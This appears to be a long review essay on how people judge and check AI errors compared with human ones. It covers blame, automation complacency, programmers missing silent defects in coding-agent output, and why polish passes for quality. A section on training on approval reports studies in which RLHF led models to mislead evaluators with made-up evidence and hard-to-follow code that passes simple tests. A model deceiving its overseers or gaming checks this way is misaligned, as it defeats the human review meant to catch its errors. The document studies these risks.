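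People sometimes still favour a machine after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues cite work from the late 1990s in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human, even after seeing the system err. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed data from an earlier study of medical care. Patients preferred the human provider when they read that both had performed equally well, but the AI when they read that it had performed better. Reading a summary of a provider's record may put people off less than watching each error happen.

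### Less blame, but less acceptance too

Renier and colleagues asked people how they felt about a mistake and what they would do about it. The 709 people in their main analysis read about John, whose application for a job or a mortgage had been wrongly rejected. Some read that a person had made the decision, and others that an algorithm had. The researchers also varied how badly John suffered and whether the algorithm usually matched or outperformed people.

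Readers found the algorithm's mistake less acceptable than the person's and had stronger negative feelings about it, such as anger. They were also more inclined to act on the algorithm's mistake, by improving or abandoning the algorithm, than on the person's, by training or firing the person. They forgave the algorithm less, yet they also blamed it less and held it less accountable. These differences did not depend on how severe the mistake was, whether it concerned a job or a mortgage, or how well the algorithm usually performed.

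People both blamed and forgave the algorithm less, which is consistent because forgiveness requires someone to blame. A person who replaces a broken kettle, for example, doesn't resent it and has nothing to forgive. The results on action are harder to interpret because firing an employee is much more serious than switching off software. People might be more willing to switch off the software even if they thought the two mistakes were equally bad.

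Companies seem to fare better when a harmful error is made by an algorithm rather than a person. Across eight experiments in *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021), consumers judged a brand less harshly when the error was an algorithm's. They thought the algorithm less capable of intending and acting, and therefore less responsible for the harm. One of the paper's real-life examples is the Apple credit card, whose users noticed that women got lower credit limits than men in the same or a weaker financial position.

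Consumers were less forgiving when the algorithm had human traits such as a name, used machine learning, did a subjective task, or interacted with customers. Modern chatbots often fit all four descriptions. The experiments predate ChatGPT, but if the pattern extends to these chatbots, a company should gain less by blaming a chatbot than by blaming an older kind of algorithm.

Bigman and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, also found that sexist hiring decisions caused less outrage when an algorithm made them, because people were less likely to see prejudice behind them. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues propose that people judge one another largely by intentions and machines largely by outcomes. If so, people should be harsher on a person when harm looks deliberate and harsher on a machine when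 it looks accidental. Most bugs and factual errors are accidents, so the proposal predicts that people will judge them more harshly in AI work. It does not easily explain why the readers of John's story blamed the algorithm less for an apparent accident.

### Mistakes by generative AI

The experiments so far used forecasting models, simple advice or imaginary algorithms. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested reactions to a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they got to use the tool and paid that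 price, not their bid, so the best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly with the complexity of the diagrams, averaging 23 cents after failures on simple ones and 25 cents after failures on complex ones. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more, because they make a tool seem unpredictable. People who had seen the AI fail on simple diagrams did end up with lower expectations of AI's usefulness.

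Bids also fell by only about 6 cents, much less than the tool's value. If its success rate carried over to the new diagrams, the chance to use it was worth about 45 cents to people who had seen one failure in ten and 25 cents to people who had seen five, a drop of 20 cents. The smaller drop in bids isn't clear evidence that people tolerated errors, since those who had seen only one failure were already bidding far below 45 cents, perhaps because they doubted their own instructions or disliked the gamble. Anthis and colleagues had no human illustrator for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether people would have been stricter with a person.

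*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) compared how students reacted to mistakes by tutors labelled as human or AI, but with only 27 students. Each student had two text-chat sessions about explaining Python code, one under each label, and the same researcher played both tutors. The tutor sometimes made mistakes, such as marking a correct answer wrong or misunderstanding a question, and students reported five under each label. Mistakes lowered students' opinion of the tutor, though students usually played the mistakes down, especially when the tutor admitted and corrected them. Vu and colleagues found no consistent difference in reactions between the two labels.

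Two students did excuse a mistake because of the tutor's label. One, whose "AI" tutor had accepted a wrong answer, said the mistake was expected because "AI doesn't remember a lot". Another said of the human tutor, "We humans make mistakes." Ten mistakes are too few to rule out even a large difference between the labels, but the excuses suggest that people can be equally tolerant of humans and machines for different reasons.

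### False claims with an AI label

Readers often don't know when a claim is false, and an AI label may affect whether they believe it. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight GPT-4-written posts about food safety and disease, in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumors that a fact-checking site had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice identifying it as AI-generated, and people rated its credibility from 1 to 5.

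The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.71. People rated true posts about 0.84 points above false ones without the notice, and about the same as false ones with it. In signal detection theory, this looks like a loss of sensitivity rather than a lower acceptance threshold, which would have raised the ratings of true posts as well.

Lin and Zhang suggest, but did not test, that people associate machines with objectivity, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, and with coldness, which hurts a careful explanation. Alternatively, people may read labelled posts less closely, which would also narrow the gap between the ratings of true and false posts. On the food posts, the notice raised the credibility of false claims by 1.42 points among people with relatively favorable views of AI and by 0.69 among people with more negative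 views.

The result conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's experiment, in which an AI label lowered belief in both true and false headlines. Lin and Zhang suggest warmer attitudes towards AI in China as an explanation, but the choice of posts may matter as much. Only four were false, and much of the effect came from the two about food. The researchers had also picked false posts that pilot readers found fairly unconvincing, so the posts' credibility had plenty of room to rise.

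The 0.71 points come from a comparison with unlabelled posts, not with posts labelled as human-written, so they are not a leniency effect. Participants saw labelled and unlabelled posts side by side, so some may have assumed that people wrote the unlabelled ones, but the researchers didn't ask.

### Continued use, blame and belief

Many of the conflicts disappear when the results are sorted by what the researchers measured.

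| Measure | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use before any visible error | Logg and colleagues | More weight on an algorithm's advice than on the same advice from people |
| Use after visible errors | Dietvorst and colleagues | People turn away from the model but not significantly from the human |
| Price offered after visible errors | Anthis and colleagues | Falls as errors increase; no human comparison |
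| Acceptance of a mistake | Renier and colleagues | Lower for an algorithm |
| Blame for a mistake | Renier and colleagues | Lower for an algorithm |
| Opinion of the company | Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi | Less negative after an algorithm's error |
| Opinion of a tutor after mistakes | Vu and colleagues | No consistent difference |
| Belief in false claims | Lin and Zhang | Higher with an AI label than with no label |

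The harsh reactions are mostly about whether to accept and keep using the algorithm, and the mild ones are about blame. Renier and colleagues found both in the same experiment, so they are compatible. A customer might excuse a bank for a software error and still not want that software to decide her next loan. It also matters who chose the algorithm. Consumers in the brand experiments were judging a company that had chosen it for them, whereas the forecasters had their own money at stake.

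Sorting the studies by what they measured doesn't reconcile Lin and Zhang's findings with Altay and Gilardi's, since both studies measured belief. It also doesn't explain why people in the 1990s kept siding with an expert system after it made errors, while people in later experiments turned away from computers that made them.

Product Picnic complains about users who happily reword a prompt over and over. The users' good humor fits the findings on blame, but their persistence doesn't fit the findings on forecasters. They may persist because trying again is quick and easy. In the admissions experiment, people had to commit to one forecaster for ten paid forecasts, while a chatbot user risks a minute or so and can correct whatever comes back. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts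 even slightly, and generated text and code are easy to modify. None of these experiments let people choose between asking a chatbot to try again and asking a colleague to, so they can't separate tolerance of machine errors from the ease of another attempt.

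## Trust in automation and reduced checking

In the forecasting experiments, people became less willing to use a statistical model after researchers showed them its errors. People who use automated systems at work usually have to find the errors themselves. If they don't look, they can keep trusting a system that is often wrong. They might then accept flawed AI work without deciding to hold AI to a lower standard.

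### How success leads to missed errors

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it). Misuse can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions, while disuse commonly follows false alarms. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), explain both mistakes partly by how well people's trust matches what the system can do. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, and it doesn't always follow from trust. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

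People can gradually come to misuse a system that is usually correct. After it does a job well several times, the user trusts it more. The user then pays less attention to the raw evidence, such as gauges or program code, and more to the system's own report or to other work. At some point the system makes an error that its report doesn't reveal. The user misses the error, counts the job as another success, and has no reason to start checking again.

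Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and some described parts of this process. One checked the AI's work at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Feedback about an automated system's errors can come late. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A bug in a program is less obvious than a grounding and may not surface for months, and by then the programmer may not connect it with the tool that wrote the code.

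People can also stop watching a system because they are busy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A busy person might therefore neglect to check even a system they doubt.

Trust can also be too general. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust in a system varies with the task. A programmer who has seen an AI write dozens of good web forms may trust it just as much with payroll calculations, where it has no record.

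### An experiment with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

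The aid handled 88 of the experiment's 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The middle row is the last row minus the first.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

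Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. These are omission errors, in which people fail to notice something because the automation didn't report it. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions although the map or gauges on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

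The students still did better overall with the aid because it helped them with the other 88 events. A manager who looked only at total scores would keep the aid and might never learn that its users missed events that almost everyone caught without it.

Trust explains only part of these results. On average, students thought the aid announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so as a group they underrated it and still failed to check it. The more often students thought it gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made. But the more strongly they agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, the more events they missed (a correlation of 0.44) and the more wrong instructions they followed (0.66). They answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than what had caused it.

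Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person to watch the instruments made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one, also made no difference. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed, presumably because it is easier to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

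Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots trained on computerized cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence they expected but that wasn't there, so people's own accounts are poor evidence of how well they checked something.

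### When a check is worth making

Checking takes time, and some checks cost more than they save. On average, a check pays when

p × d × L > c

A check is worth making when pdL > c, where p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the time lost if the error gets through, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and finds 60% of errors, and each error that gets through adds 500 minutes of later work. If 10% of outputs contain an error, a check saves 30 minutes of later work on average, so it is well worth making. If only 1% do, it saves 3 minutes, for a net loss of 7. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 3.3%.

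A user who skips the check when the AI's error rate is 1% will sometimes miss an error but is still using their time well. Skipping it is a bias only if the user has misjudged the situation, most likely by underestimating the probability of an error (p) or the loss it would cause (L).

Reduced checking can cause people to underestimate p. Suppose the true error rate is 10%, but a user only glances at each output and catches one error in five, so they see errors in 2% of outputs. If they take that as the true rate, they will expect a thorough 10-minute check to save 6 minutes, when it would save 30. Luck can also mislead them, since a system that is wrong one time in ten has about a 35% chance of getting ten jobs in a row right. An occasional thorough check is therefore worth more than the formula implies, because it also shows the user whether their estimate of p is accurate.

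The formula doesn't describe Skitka's students very well. They overestimated how often the aid failed, and they could check it just by looking at another part of the screen. They may have cared little about mistakes in an exercise done for course credit, which would make L small. But the students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and reported putting in as much effort, so they don't seem to have saved anything by checking less.

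### Programmers overseeing AI

The best-known early study of this problem in programming is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* by Perry and colleagues (2023). They gave people security-related programming tasks, with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. People with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Codex is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how secure AI-written code is today, but the mismatch between people's confidence and the security of their code has persisted.

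Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar mismatch among 36 people using a coding agent, which edits program files by itself. Each person completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it was wrong and visibly failed the required automatic checks. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

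Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, their average confidence was almost as high for code with an unfixed defect (4.12) as for code they had fixed (4.30).

Most participants checked the code, but many of their checks could not have found the defect. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the required checks. In 23 of those, they ran a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the defect. Five times, the participant had that evidence on the screen but didn't recognize what it meant.

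For instance, one task was to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would look thorough and pass, while one with a charge and an equal refund would give the wrong balance and expose the defect. Many participants put effort into a check whose d in the formula was close to zero, and some then felt reassured by it.

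Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If we use these rates as d in the earlier example, a 10-minute check is worth the time for an advanced programmer once about 3.5% of outputs are flawed, but for a beginner only once about 12% are. These figures are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, they suggest that beginners who skip a check may be right that it isn't worth the time, and that the real problem is that they accept work they can't evaluate.

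Feedback seemed to help. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of the improvement. They made extra checks no more often than before, but chose better where to make them. Their confidence hardly changed.

The benefit of seeing the agent fail may be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. This is consistent with a single success being enough to restore trust, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

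Some of this reduced checking may have been reasonable. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would do more checking on more serious work. But a person who knowingly skips a check should be unsure whether the code is right, and most of those who missed a defect said they were confident. They seem to have underestimated the chance that code which passed the checks was defective, perhaps understandably, since the researchers had planted defects in half of it.

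People also sometimes accept AI output without checking it on their own projects. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 students and professional developers program for an hour each while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions and judged whether each showed a cognitive bias. They found one in 56% of the 808 actions that involved an LLM and in 44% of the others. In 102 of the LLM actions, they saw a preference for the suggester, a category that includes automation bias. One developer, who didn't want to deal with web page code, pasted in a complete solution from ChatGPT without reading it. When it failed, he kept pasting in unread code from another AI tool until something ran without errors.

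Some of these categories could hardly apply to work without an LLM, which would exaggerate the difference. But a set of categories devised before LLMs gave similar figures, 54% and 43%. A more serious problem is that developers later undid or discarded LLM actions labelled as biased about as often as LLM actions overall (29.8% and 29.5%). Many of the supposed biases may have been harmless shortcuts, or the developers may not have noticed the harm.

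### From missed errors to a double standard

These experiments show that people miss errors in automated work, but not that they would catch the same errors in a person's work. To test that, Skitka would have needed a third group of students with a human assistant who made the same twelve mistakes. A record of good work could equally lead people to miss a colleague's errors. A programmer whose changes have been sound for years probably gets quicker reviews than a newcomer, and when that programmer makes a serious mistake, the reviewer may miss it.

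Lee and See describe an experiment that varied whether people thought they were working with a machine or a person. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. Both were actually the same automatic controller. Their decision to hand over control depended more on trust when they thought they were dealing with a machine, possibly because people feel solely responsible for the result when they work with a machine but share the responsibility with a human partner. That would give them more reason to check a machine's work. Lee and See also cite research in which people were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated one.

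By contrast, programmers in the Saarland University comparison questioned an AI assistant less than a human partner, but the two also made different suggestions, which may explain the result.

If reduced checking causes leniency towards AI, it should mainly lower people's sensitivity rather than their acceptance threshold. The results on silent defects partly fit this, because participants who handed over faulty code mostly believed it met every requirement, so they had missed the fault rather than decided to tolerate it. But Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants rejected or "fixed" code that was already correct, so their results don't give a figure for sensitivity.

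Trust in automation explains reduced checking better for people who use AI than for people who review its work. A user has asked for the output, has often seen the same tool succeed, and wants to get on with the next task. A reviewer who receives a change labelled as AI-written may never have used the tool that produced it, so any trust they have in it must come from what they have heard or experienced elsewhere. Reputation can be enough to affect trust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but rumors that understated how common false alarms were counteracted the effect. In most of the experiments on writing, though, the AI label lowered people's opinion of the work, so it might make reviewers suspicious and lead them to check more carefully.

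A reviewer who sees changes from the same agent every day is more like a user, so any leniency should grow with experience. A single session with labelled code could miss this. The little evidence available doesn't show such growth. In the experiment on silent defects, people who often delegated work to AI agents fixed the defects about as well as people who seldom did. However, it had 36 participants and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

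## Polish, expectations and blame as reasons for leniency

Three explanations for leniency toward AI work, unlike experience with the tool, could also apply to people who have never used it. The work may look more careful than it is. People may expect less of a machine than of a colleague. They may also see little point in criticizing something that can't be lazy, feel hurt or learn from the criticism.

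### Why polish passes for quality

People tend to take fluency, the ease with which they read or understand something, as a sign of truth. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes experiments in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easy to read or the speech was easy to understand. Repeating a statement has the same effect. The usual explanation is that people have learned from experience that fluent statements are more often true. This habit is reasonable because a valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out. But people notice the feeling of ease more than its source, so they may judge an argument more favorably because its font is clear.

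Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that people thought an author less intelligent when the text was needlessly complex. An LLM can write clearly about any subject, including ones it gets wrong, so readers may think it more competent than it is.

In human work, polish has often been a sign of effort too. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for short projects. Before LLMs, tailoring an application more closely to the job, by one standard deviation, helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully. After LLMs became common, tailoring no longer predicted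 success. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Employers seem to have learned to give tailored cover letters less weight. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring a cover letter and getting a reply fell by 52% after the site introduced the tool. The fall began within a month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers in general also came to rely more on workers' reputation scores. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and tailoring lost value even in letters written without it.

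This suggests that polish may not make people lenient for long, since they can evidently learn to discount it. Code reviewers might learn more slowly because they usually read one change at a time. An employer on the site received about 50 bids per job and could see immediately that they had all become well written.

Some experiments have tested how readers respond to polished AI text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read scientific texts either in the original or after a series of AI models had passed them along to one another. Readers found the passed-along versions more credible, by 0.64 points for one text and 0.90 for another, whether the original was cautious or assertive. They also thought the new version of the cautious text had a more appropriate level of confidence. The rewriting had less effect on what people intended to do.

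Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, describe a "Fluency Trap", in which people trust well-written falsehoods. When given no help, their 81 participants rated fabricated texts 6.28 on average and true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment compared true texts with false ones but did not compare polished texts with clumsy ones. Readers who lack the facts might also fail to spot a fabrication in bad prose.

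Even if polish misleads people, that isn't a double standard. A reviewer who is taken in by tidy code from anyone will show no attribution bias in a label-swap experiment, but may still pass more flawed AI work. Suppose a reviewer approves every tidy change and rejects every untidy one, and that, to use invented figures, 80% of flawed AI changes are tidy but only 40% of flawed human ones are, because a hurried colleague leaves both bugs and mess. The reviewer will then pass flawed AI changes at twice the rate of flawed human ones. The leniency effect would be zero, although colleagues would probably see this as favoritism towards AI.

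### Training on approval

LLM training might make a model's flawed output look better than flawed human work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well with the second. If the raters miss some kinds of error, the training can reward outputs that look right but contain those errors.

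Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using small models that are now several generations old. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, along with its argument for that answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF.

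The researchers tried two scoring models for the questions, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they used passing the two easiest tests as a stand-in for human approval. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. It also gives the share of all the evaluators' judgments that were mistaken.

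| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Mistaken judgments, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, scored on general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing more tests.

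On the questions, the trained model's wrong answers did look better. Before training, its responses might begin by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. After training, they consistently supported one side and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics.

By contrast, the model's faulty programs became more tangled after training and had fewer helper functions, the small named parts that make code easier to follow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which were usually simple, and the programs passed them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and its faults were easier to spot. The experiment suggests that training can produce code that passes the checks people usually make, but it is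 poor evidence that tidy code misleads people.

The experiment also had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the software had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The scoring models didn't receive the texts at all. Training could therefore make answers more persuasive but do little to make them more accurate. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code.

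Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general preferences, a newer model and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model's score no longer improved while its performance on the task got worse. When they went back to the shortened texts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the score still didn't rise as accuracy fell. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They still think that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. The original figures show how often people approved those particular wrong outputs, but they are a poor guide to how much ordinary training increases the problem.

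*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, RLHF also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression. This supports the idea that training can make answers both more pleasing and more misleading, but it doesn't show that evaluators got worse at catching errors.

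### Plausible faults in code

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that faults in generated code are harder to spot than faults in human-written code. People make programming mistakes for many reasons, including memory lapses, overconfidence and misread requirements. A reviewer who thinks about the problem differently has a good chance of noticing the mistake. An LLM produces likely sequences of code, so even its faulty code resembles correct code.

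He also argues that AI removes a natural check on programmers' understanding. Programmers who change an unfamiliar program by hand have to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. When they review an AI's change instead, they can approve it without understanding it if it passes the automated tests, and they may not realize how little they understand. In one line of research, people thought they understood devices such as can openers and photocopiers in far more detail than they did. Easy-to-read code could create the same illusion.

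Nobody has tested the central claim by comparing how often reviewers catch human and AI faults of the same seriousness, and it isn't obviously true. People also write tidy, plausible programs that solve the wrong problem, and programmers often complain that generated code is cluttered. "Likely sequences of code" is an incomplete description of what models produce, because developers also train them on whether their programs pass tests. That training should remove many obvious faults, which could leave reviewers with fewer faults to find but a larger share of subtle ones.

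Researchers could test the effect of polish directly by planting the same fault in a tidy and a messy version of the same program, then showing reviewers each version under both labels, AI-written and human-written. If reviewers missed the fault more often in the tidy version under both labels, polish would be the cause. If they did so only when the program was labelled AI-written, the cause would be the combination of polish and the label.

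### Good for a machine

People may also praise AI work because they expected worse. The psychologist Monica Biernat's shifting-standards model describes how this happens with social groups. People adjust what words such as "tall" and "good" mean to fit the group they are describing. They might call a woman of 5 feet 9 inches tall and a man of the same height average, while knowing that both measure 69 inches. The model could explain why women on the softball team got both more cheers and more time on the bench than men, because a hit can be good for a woman, but choosing who plays means comparing her with everyone on the team.

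The same thing could happen with code. Suppose a reviewer expects six bugs in an AI's change and two in a colleague's change of the same size. The reviewer rates each change from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning "about what I expected" and one point more or less for every two bugs below or above that:

rating = 3 + (bugs expected − bugs found) / 2

A reviewer gives an AI's change with four bugs a 4, or "good", and a colleague's change with two bugs a 3, though the colleague's work is better. If the AI's change were labelled as a colleague's, the reviewer would give it a 2. A researcher who saw only the ratings would conclude that the reviewer was very lenient towards AI.

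If the reviewer had to choose one change to merge, the result would be different. They would pick the colleague's, because they would have to compare the two directly. A bug count would also favor the colleague, with two bugs against four, because each bug counts the same whoever wrote it. But a choice between two bad changes doesn't show whether the reviewer would accept either, so it helps to also set a fixed requirement, such as "no bug that loses customer data". A bug count includes only the bugs the reviewer finds, so it can't correct for careless checking.

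Forced choices remove the effect of a shifting scale, but people can still be biased when they choose, as they were with the encyclopedia paragraphs and Queneau's exercises, so shifting standards can't explain those results. Shifting standards could, however, have led experiments with ratings to underestimate the penalty for AI, if some people gave an AI story extra credit for being better than they expected.

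The best available evidence on expectations goes against the idea that low expectations make people lenient. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told half the participants that a marketing professional had written them and the other half that AI-powered marketing software had. People trusted the software less to write a good slogan. If they had been judging the slogans against their expectations, they should have rated the software's slogans higher, but they rated them lower. Low expectations seem to have made the slogans look worse. However, the researchers asked about trust after people had read the slogans, so the low trust may have come partly from the low ratings.

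The explanation also fits both leniency and harshness unless researchers measure expectations first, because people who expect little of AI should be lenient and those who expect a lot should be harsh. The participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments expected far too much of a statistical model, and many turned against it when they saw its errors. A programmer who was impressed in 2023 that an AI could write a working function might now be annoyed by a single bug. So if shifting standards do cause leniency, it should shrink as people come to expect more of AI.

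### Criticism and effort

Criticizing a colleague's work can improve the colleague as well as the work, but it can also hurt their feelings. When the work is an AI's, some reviewers might stop writing comments because nobody will learn from them, while others might be blunter than they would dare to be with a person. Renier and colleagues found that blaming a machine less does not mean accepting its mistakes.

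A third possibility is that people contribute less when a machine has done the creative part. At the end of the slogan experiment, Nikolova and colleagues invited participants to suggest their own slogan. About 26% did so, and the AI label reduced this by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13%. Participants also found judging slogans slightly less meaningful when they thought an AI had written them, but the difference was less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale and was not statistically significant in either country alone.

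The reduction in suggestions was about 4.5 points among the Dutch participants and less than one point among the Americans. But this difference could be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that the Dutch are more easily discouraged. The researchers suggest that people may think their own ideas are less necessary when a machine can do the job, though they didn't test this.

Abel and Johnson found the opposite in their short-story experiment. People who thought ChatGPT had written the story typed about 19% more words in a one-minute copying task. This result covers only participants who chose to do the task so they could read the ending. Copying text also takes less imagination than thinking of a slogan.

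Neither task was much like checking for errors. If the slogan result extended to code review, a reviewer might notice an awkward design in an AI's change but not bother to suggest a better one. More flawed work would get through, even though the reviewer didn't rate it more highly. But reviewing is part of a programmer's job, whereas thinking up a slogan was optional. The reviewer may also have to maintain the code later, which is a good reason to object now.

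Beliefs about how hard the maker worked could also affect judgments. People often use effort as a guide to quality, especially when quality is hard to assess. A machine's output seems to take almost no effort, so this habit should make people value it less. It could produce leniency only indirectly. For example, someone might think it unfair to demand perfection of a draft that took ten seconds, though nobody has tested that idea.

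### Work that users have commissioned

Users may be lenient towards AI output because they think of it as partly their own. They chose the task, wrote the prompt and perhaps rejected several earlier versions. People tend to overvalue things they have helped to make, so a user might defend a generated report against criticism they would accept of a colleague's report.

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) provides some evidence against this. Across three studies, 651 regular AI users in the US and UK recalled one creative work they had made with AI and one they had made without it. They felt less authentic when making the AI-assisted work and thought it reflected less of who they were. These are the average ratings from the second study, on seven-point scales.

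| Rating by the maker | Made without AI | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Creativity | 5.36 | 4.48 |
| Effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |

The difference in quality disappeared once the researchers controlled for effort. People apparently thought the AI-assisted work was worse because they had put less effort into it. The difference in authenticity remained, so people can feel detached from a work without thinking it badly made.

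Participants chose which works to recall, and they may have remembered a cherished personal project as their work without AI and a routine job as their work with it. In the second study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or home-improvement project as their work without AI, but only 25 chose one as their work with it. Carson and colleagues also had no independent measure of quality, so the AI-assisted works may really have been slightly worse.

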